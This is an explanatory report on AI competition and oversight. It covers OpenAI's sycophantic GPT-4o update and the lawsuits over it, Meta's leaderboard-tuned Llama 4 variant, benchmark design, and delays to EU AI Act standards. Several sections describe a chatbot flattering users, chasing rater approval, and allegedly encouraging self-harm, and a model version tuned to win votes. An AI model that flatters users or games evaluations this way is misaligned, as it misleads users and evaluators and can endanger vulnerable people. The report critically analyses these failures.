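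### How approval can reward a harmful trait

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write responses to sample requests and scores them using a mix of reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Further training then makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

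Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.58. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68, so training makes flattery more common.

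OpenAI believes something similar happened. Its early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users press the button when they read a reply, before they know how the advice will turn out, so someone who likes being told to act on an angry impulse may regret it a week later.

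The user trial that OpenAI used to approve the release was a poor safeguard for the same reason. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had already trained the model to do well on. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model by something other than its popularity.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would treat hallucination (made-up information), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence against the update is expert judgement. It also promised to:

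- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These are company rules, so OpenAI decides what counts as a serious enough problem and can change the rules again.

Both the Raine family and Florida quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which it began to release 13 days after Adam Raine's death, so the admission cannot show what the model was like when he used it. OpenAI's statement that it had been discussing sycophancy for some time is more useful to the family because it suggests that the company knew of the risk before the update.

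### The private and state lawsuits

The Raines' claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Besides damages, they want the court to order safeguards, which include age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Some US states have since passed laws that require chatbots to follow crisis protocols. Carrier Management (2025) reported that after the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use of ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress.

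Dozens of private suits against the company followed. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market for fear of falling behind. The same organisation filed three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI is contesting such claims. It asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

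On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers while knowing that it could give dangerous advice. The office also objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm or manage a person's healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes. As evidence, it cites a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news.

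Florida's main claims rest on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under a test that Florida quotes, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A court could therefore count a benefit to competition in OpenAI's favour. Florida lists inadequate safety testing among the unfair practices, so a judge may have to decide how much testing is enough. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Ten thousand violations, for example, could cost $100 million.

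Florida's complaint also repeats the Raine family's account of the GPT-4o launch, in places almost word for word. Much of the detail in both complaints comes from the press, so the number of lawsuits containing this account is little evidence of whether it is true.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits and share counsel. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and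 failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

The states seek penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Their approach follows New Mexico's case against Meta, as described in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. This approach lets a state focus on what the company knew and told the public, but the state still has to show that the product was less safe than the company claimed.

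OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger guardrails. These measures may help future users, but they don't show whether the company's earlier statements were true when it made them. OpenAI also asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". As in the race game, a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so even one that wants to be careful has a commercial reason to make this request.

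By mid-October 2026, the eight state suits had not moved past the complaint stage, and OpenAI had responded to them in press statements but not in court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* expects the company to argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's output as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added strong protections.

### Did competition cause the failures?

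Competition caused a failure if a rival's actions led OpenAI to drop or shorten a check that would have caught the fault. There is fairly good evidence that Google influenced the date of the May 2024 launch. The sources are anonymous, but several gave Kahn and colleagues the same explanation, and the timing is consistent with it. OpenAI's fallback plan also suggests that the date was fixed regardless of the test results, although it let the company keep the date without releasing a model that had failed.

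A launch schedule from before OpenAI learned of Google's plans would be much better evidence. A date later than mid-May would strongly support the family's claim that Altman moved the launch forward, but the claim would fail if OpenAI had planned on mid-May all along. Such a schedule may come out in the lawsuits.

A one-day lead is too short to win many customers or gather much data, so the advantage of launching first was mainly publicity. Investors may be another source of pressure. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said Altman pushed to release o1, another model, quickly in September 2024, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Competition for capital could hurry a launch even if no rival had an event planned.

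It is much less clear that the rushed testing missed a fault. Apart from the contested persuasion result, neither the press reports nor the family's complaint identifies a fault that longer testing would have found. To connect Google's event to Adam Raine's death, the family would need to show that OpenAI planned tests of long conversations about self-harm and then dropped them to meet the deadline.

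The evidence for blaming competition is weaker still for the April 2025 update. OpenAI did not mention a rival or a deadline in its accounts of the update, though this proves little, because a company has little reason to volunteer such a detail. But OpenAI ran its usual checks, and none of them measured sycophancy, so another week of them would probably have produced more good results. The missing test and the decision to discount the experts' doubts are enough to explain the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the people who rate the answers, and that can happen at a company with no competitors.

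Internal messages could change this assessment, for example by showing that managers refused to delay the update because of a competitor's release, or added the thumbs-up signal to stop users from switching to another chatbot. Evidence that OpenAI wanted more engagement would not be enough, because even a monopolist wants customers to enjoy its product and come back. It would also help to know whether developers under less commercial pressure had a release test for sycophancy. If they had none either, the field probably had not yet learned to treat sycophancy as a release problem.

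The courts may never decide whether competition was to blame. To win under consumer protection law, a state has to prove that OpenAI deceived its users or treated them unfairly, but not why the company was in a hurry.

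## Llama 4 and the public leaderboard used to compare models

In early 2025, the closest thing to a common test for people choosing between chatbots was Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. That April, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high Arena score, but the score belonged to a different version from the one it released.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

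A visitor to the leaderboard's site types a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the visitor.

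Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the Arena's scale, leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

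A model that is 25 points ahead should win about 54% of its contests, and one that is 100 points ahead about 64%. The method can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never met directly. But it assumes that the results are a fair sample of each model's performance.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Arena site had collected more than 240,000 votes and that its visitors mostly agreed with expert raters. The site filled a gap by letting visitors ask anything, because multiple-choice exams no longer resembled what people did with chatbots. By April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. The industry treated the ranking much like a standard, although no recognised body had approved the Arena's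 method the way ISO's members approve a standard.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick. In the same sentence, it cited a score of 1417 on LMArena (the operators' name for the site) for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed it was the model Meta had released, but noticed plainer answers when they tried the released one.

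On 8 April the operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human judges. They added the released version to the site and promised to update their policies. By 11 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

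Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is harsher in its headline than in its text, which notes that the Arena had no specific rule against customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But Meta had not warned readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Critics also suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which the company disputed, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts. (HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.)

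The experimental version won real votes from people who preferred its answers without knowing its name, just as trial users had liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The published contests do not show how much of the gap between the two versions came from style, because they may have differed in other ways too. There is no evidence that the episode injured anyone, but it made the comparison misleading, since anyone who chose Maverick for its score got a different version from the one that earned it.

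The leaderboard's operators responded within days, but only after users had compared the two versions of Llama 4. They could do so because Meta had released one of the versions.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, released at the end of April, that the Arena's problems went well beyond Llama 4. They combined several datasets covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site itself in the first three months of 2025 to find models that developers were testing under cover names.

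"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the weeks before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many versions at the same time and publish only the best score.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers learned much more from the site than others:

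- **Contests.** On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all contests. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.
- **Data.** OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the test questions and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them.
- **Retirement.** The operators had officially retired 47 models, but had stopped showing 205 almost entirely, mostly without telling the developers.

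Visitors' questions are valuable because a developer can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the Arena's style. Its win rate against a comparison model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but its performance on other kinds of task improved little.

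Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said their experience submitting models had prompted the study. LMArena, which operates the site, also has a stake in the dispute. It replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

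LMArena is right that the training experiment did not measure Arena scores. It used ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result shows that a model can learn the Arena's style of question, but not how many places it would climb on the leaderboard. LMArena also objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

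The two sides also disagree about whether the testing policy was secret. LMArena had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in its reply it promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear.

### What choosing the best of 27 does to a score

If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, their scores will still differ, because each depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level.

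Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. According to Stanford HAI, only 22 points separated the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI in March 2026. A developer could therefore move from fourth place to nearly first without improving its model.

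LMArena answered that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected noise. They were, but a developer who keeps only the highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger point is that the advantage shrinks as new people vote. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is half the one above, a difference that four times as many votes would explain.

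Votes cast after the developer has made its choice do not have this bias. If they make up three-quarters of a model's votes, an initial error of 20 points falls to 5. But most publicity comes at launch, when the score includes the fewest new votes.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. With three versions, the expected error would be about 8 points instead of 20. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

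These calculations assume that the versions are equally good. If they differ, private testing also helps the developer find the one that visitors like best, and that advantage does not fade. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. Users benefit only if the developer then releases that model and the qualities that win votes are the ones users need. Noise of 20 points cannot explain Maverick's fall of 30 places, since only four models stood between Cohere's identical copies.

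### How quickly a test can stop separating models

Developers often turn to harder tests when leading models score alike on old ones. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1%.

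The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what information the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's common setup is the same for all developers' models, while an adapted setup uses the memory features a developer built for its own model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Common setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Below 1% | – |
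| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July, public games only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the November scores in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" and "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

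In the adapted setup, the test had almost no room left to show improvement six months after its launch, but in the common setup it could still separate the leading models in November. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did before each move. The model's scores across all these runs ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, so a score means little without the settings used to produce it.

OpenAI complained in July that the common setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Its own products keep the reasoning and summarise long records. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable if the test is meant to show what a customer will get. The common setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions. By OpenAI's account, the official test made its product look worse, whereas the tested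 version of Maverick had looked better than the released one.

ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the setup. It warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

### What a "hallucination rate" of 59% means

A benchmark's result can also mislead readers through the name of its measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. The models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The researchers, who work for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, define the hallucination rate as

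incorrect answers / (partly correct + incorrect + unanswered).

The formula leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, answers 59% of the rest incorrectly and declines the others. Its hallucination rate is 59%, but only 11.8% of all its responses are wrong (0.20 × 0.59). The same calculation gives the last column below for three models Jackson and colleagues tested.

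| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, yet it gives wrong answers almost twice as often as the invented model. An accuracy of 80% is well above what current models achieve. The highest on the test in September 2026 was 67%, according to Artificial Analysis.

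The last column is more useful for knowing how often a chatbot will be wrong, while the hallucination rate is better for judging whether a model admits that it does not know. Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The invented model would score 68 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about −6.

The definition of hallucination rate confuses even specialist writers. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers. The article then reports that one Gemini model had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to 142% of the answers. If a company advertised a low hallucination rate, a court deciding whether the claim was deceptive would first have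 to ask what an ordinary buyer took it to mean.

### What benchmarks measure for consumers

Developers publish scores on capability tests far more often than on safety tests. The 2026 *AI Index Report* checked which results developers had published for seven prominent models. Nearly all of the models had published scores on shared tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. Most results were missing for nine tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them.

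Stanford HAI notes that developers do run internal safety tests, but the blanks appear because they seldom publish results on a common set of tests that outsiders could compare. Agreeing on common tests is difficult partly because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Several leading models earned good ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get round its safeguards.

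A published score is also only as reliable as the test behind it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined that quality, but almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

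Bean and colleagues give an example of how a sound exam for people can be a poor test for a model. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score does not show how well the model will handle larger numbers, which may appear in a household budget or a loan. The review covers academic papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about companies' private tests. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

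Some benchmark questions are also faulty, though it is unclear how many. Stanford HAI reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine popular benchmarks were invalid. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the first 50 questions that a detection method flags, so the rate for a whole benchmark could be much lower.

### Consumer criteria for financial chatbots

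Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, has tried to write criteria from the buyer's point of view. In April 2026, its *AI in Consumer Finance* warned that competition to lead in AI may outpace shared standards, benchmarks and guardrails, and make it harder to build in consumer protection early. Consumer Reports inferred this from companies' incentives and did not measure the effect. In its survey of 4,073 US adults, 75% were at least somewhat concerned about bias or unfair treatment from AI in financial services, and 8% thought current laws protected them adequately.

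Later that year it published Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, which sets out nine principles and breaks each into criteria, indicators and test procedures. Despite the name, it is one organisation's proposal, although academics, regulators and financial companies commented on drafts. Some of the principles, such as privacy and security, are familiar. Others address faults that a test of knowledge would miss:

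- **Honesty** rules out sycophancy, which Consumer Reports does not regard as a mere technical fault.
- **Loyalty** means putting the customer's financial interests ahead of the company's.
- **Vigor** means telling customers about rights and options that they may not know to ask for.

In *Test AI, Against What?*, Delicia Hand illustrates the last of these with the example of a woman whose bank's app refuses her a car loan because of her "credit profile". The bank does not tell her that she is entitled to a more specific reason, can dispute wrong information and can ask for a person to review the file. A tester could check whether the app's message includes each of these statements without seeing the model's code. Hand, who directs this work at Consumer Reports, argues that banks rarely volunteer such information because they seldom gain when customers push back.

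In April 2026, US bank regulators issued guidance, known as SR 26-2, that defines the risk of a faulty model mainly as harm to the bank. It excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, because the technology is new and changing quickly. Existing consumer protection law still applies, but examiners have no agreed test for applying it to chatbots.

Some of the new criteria are hard to apply. One Consumer Reports indicator is that users do not face "overly aggressive" marketing. This can be tested only through a more specific requirement, that the company get consent for unsolicited offers and let people opt out. Other indicators concern internal records, which an outside tester cannot see. The categories are also still changing. Consumer Reports used 12 provisional headings in April and five in a companion paper in June (Consumer Reports, 2026).

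### What a regulator could rely on

There can be good reasons to replace benchmarks often. Once every leading model passes a test, the test can no longer rank them, and old questions may have leaked into training data. ARC Prize says it designed its benchmark series to change as AI improves. A regulator that kept an outdated test for the sake of stability would learn less from it each year.

Regulators, however, often need a minimum requirement rather than a ranking. If every banking chatbot correctly explains how to dispute a refusal, the test no longer distinguishes between products, but customers are better off. A high pass rate is a problem only if developers have trained on the questions without fixing the underlying fault. A regulator could therefore keep the requirement fixed and change the questions, as driving examiners do. Stanford HAI describes a similar proposal, with supervised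 tests, secure conditions, regularly refreshed questions and delayed release of results.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set limits on AI. Perplexity would not serve this purpose because it does not measure how a product treats its users.

Consumer Reports' way of testing might have revealed the switch between the two versions of Maverick, which testing with fresh questions would not have. It buys cars anonymously from dealers, and it tests financial apps by opening ordinary accounts and moving small sums through them. Hand suggests regulators could cite the published procedures and banks could run them before release. The procedures have no legal force unless a regulator adopts them, whereas the EU has asked its standards bodies for specifications that would carry legal weight.

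But anonymous testing is slow, and a company may replace the model within weeks of the test, as Anthropic's Opus releases show. A regulator would need to record the version and settings it tested, require companies to report significant changes, and repeat at least the most important checks after each change.

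## The EU AI Act and its missing technical standards

Companies that follow a technical standard requested and approved by the EU gain a legal benefit that Consumer Reports' test procedures don't provide. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act does the same for systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

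The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. The committee's experts write each standard by consensus. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it then checks whether the finished text covers what the law requires. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, companies that follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that their products meet the requirements the standard covers.

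Companies do not have to use a harmonised standard. They can show compliance another way, but then they must devise their own test and pass it, and a regulator may reject both the test and the result.

### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has to state that level in the instructions for use.

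Suppose a bank wants software to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would not. One program approves everybody, so it is right 90% of the time. Another refuses 70 of the 100 who would not repay, but also 90 who would, so it is right 88% of the time. The bank may well prefer the less accurate program because it avoids most of the bad loans, but applicants who would repay are better off with the first, which approves all of them.

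The Act therefore leaves the developer to decide which errors matter most, whose records to test the program on, whether error rates may differ between men and women, and how far accuracy may fall as the economy changes. A standard could specify the measures and the test procedure, but it might still let the developer set the minimum accuracy, because an error rate acceptable for a loan would be too high in surgery.

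Human oversight raises similar problems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Without a standard, a bank could claim that an employee who gets 20 seconds to approve each of its software's decisions is providing effective oversight. A standard could require a test in which the bank slips known mistakes into the files and counts how many the employee catches.

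A manufacturer can also lose the right to assess its own product when standards are missing. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it has to pay an outside assessor. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" in place of the missing standards, but these were late too.

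### From the first request to the new dates

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August |
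| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the rules |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard comes out |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

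The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation shows that Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July. These dates contradict Parliament's briefing, which gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it.

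The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started to apply. The negotiators had expected to agree in late April, but disagreed about the treatment of products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies therefore had to prepare for a deadline that legislators were about to postpone. The Omnibus gave them 16 more months for listed uses and 12 for regulated products.

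The first standard came out 41 months after the Commission's request. It covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its checks, records and responsibilities. A company could follow it fully and still not know how to measure the accuracy of its credit-scoring tool. The standards on the remaining requirements were still in development in October 2026, 14 months before the first of the new dates. They could still be finished by then, but companies also need time to apply them. If the accuracy standard is published in the summer of 2027, a developer will have about half a year to test its product and fix any problems.

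By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, although these change faster than other AI products. The Act's obligations for these models have applied since August 2025. The Commission points their developers to a code of practice, which it describes as comparable to a harmonised standard. Following the code can help a developer show that it complies, but does not bring a presumption of conformity.

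### Why the standards were late

The Omnibus gives late standards as a reason for its new dates but doesn't explain why they were late. Part of the reason is probably that the Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the committee had to start from requirements that legislators were still negotiating. The Commission did not update its request to match the final law until June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, and then allowed only about two months. At ISO, the enquiry vote alone takes 12 weeks, so the August deadline was realistic only for drafts that were nearly finished.

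The standards were also difficult to write. The request covers eight articles of the Act, on matters from data quality to cybersecurity, and the standards have to work for both an exam-scoring tool and a surgical robot. NIST's Jesse Dunietz pointed out that the science of evaluation is unsettled even for the older predictive systems behind many high-risk uses, such as credit scoring.

The Commission's own checks take time too. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the drafts. The Commission argues that early comments catch faults that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard, as often happened when it relied on outside consultants.

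None of these causes depends on competition between AI companies. A committee writing standards for a monopolist would have faced the same unfinished law and unsettled science. The delay supports the claim that standards take longer than product cycles, but not the claim that competition caused it. Competing companies could still have influenced the work through the experts they sent to the committee, but outsiders have little chance of finding out whether they did.

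### The complaint about secrecy

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The campaign group had earlier asked for the affiliations and one working group's minutes, but Commission officials replied that they did not have them. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing standards projects are confidential.

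The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so confidentiality in drafting them matters more than it would for ordinary industry documents. If a standard determines how a bank measures wrongly refused loans, it affects the rights of borrowers, who cannot see who wrote it or what alternatives the experts rejected.

The Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity and that it is not allowed to dictate their technical content. It does monitor the work through seven officials registered as non-voting observers and through reports that the standards bodies must submit every six months, which include how they have involved consumers and other groups. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

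In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on whether it had legal means to require more openness (Anjinho, 2026). *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged it to push those bodies towards more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

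The standards bodies can ignore this encouragement. They might object that openness would delay the work further, and a new round of public comments probably would. But publishing the names of the experts' employers and the minutes of past meetings would add little delay, because the bodies would not have to collect and answer comments before the next vote.

### Postponing rules to stay competitive

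The simplest argument for the delay is that it would be unfair to penalize a company for failing a requirement that nobody has said how to test. The European Parliament and Council argue similarly in the preamble to the Omnibus that, without standards and national authorities in place, compliance would have cost too much to justify keeping the original date. This argument does not depend on Europe having rivals in AI.

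Supporters of the competitiveness argument want simpler rules as well as more time. Philip Haynes describes the debate in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for a research project on AI. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI. Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament, promoted the Omnibus as a way to cut bureaucracy and help start-ups. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and later deadlines, while some civil society groups saw the changes as a retreat from consumer and human rights.

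The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so it does not put European companies at an obvious disadvantage in their home market. The argument that it puts start-ups at a disadvantage is stronger, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over far more sales.

The Omnibus gives providers a new reason to launch high-risk systems early. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the rules start to apply, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid requirements that would bind an identical tool launched a month later. A company that often updates its product gains little from this exemption, but for a tool that seldom changes, launching early now brings a legal advantage as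 well as a commercial one.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time. Unlike the civil society groups, she wanted the Omnibus to loosen the Act, which she thinks overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

Some of the Omnibus's changes are more than cosmetic. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, which may take some products out of the high-risk class. The Omnibus also moves machinery to separate rules and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. But providers still have to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" without a standard for it. If CEN and CENELEC are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 between enforcing vague rules and postponing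 them.

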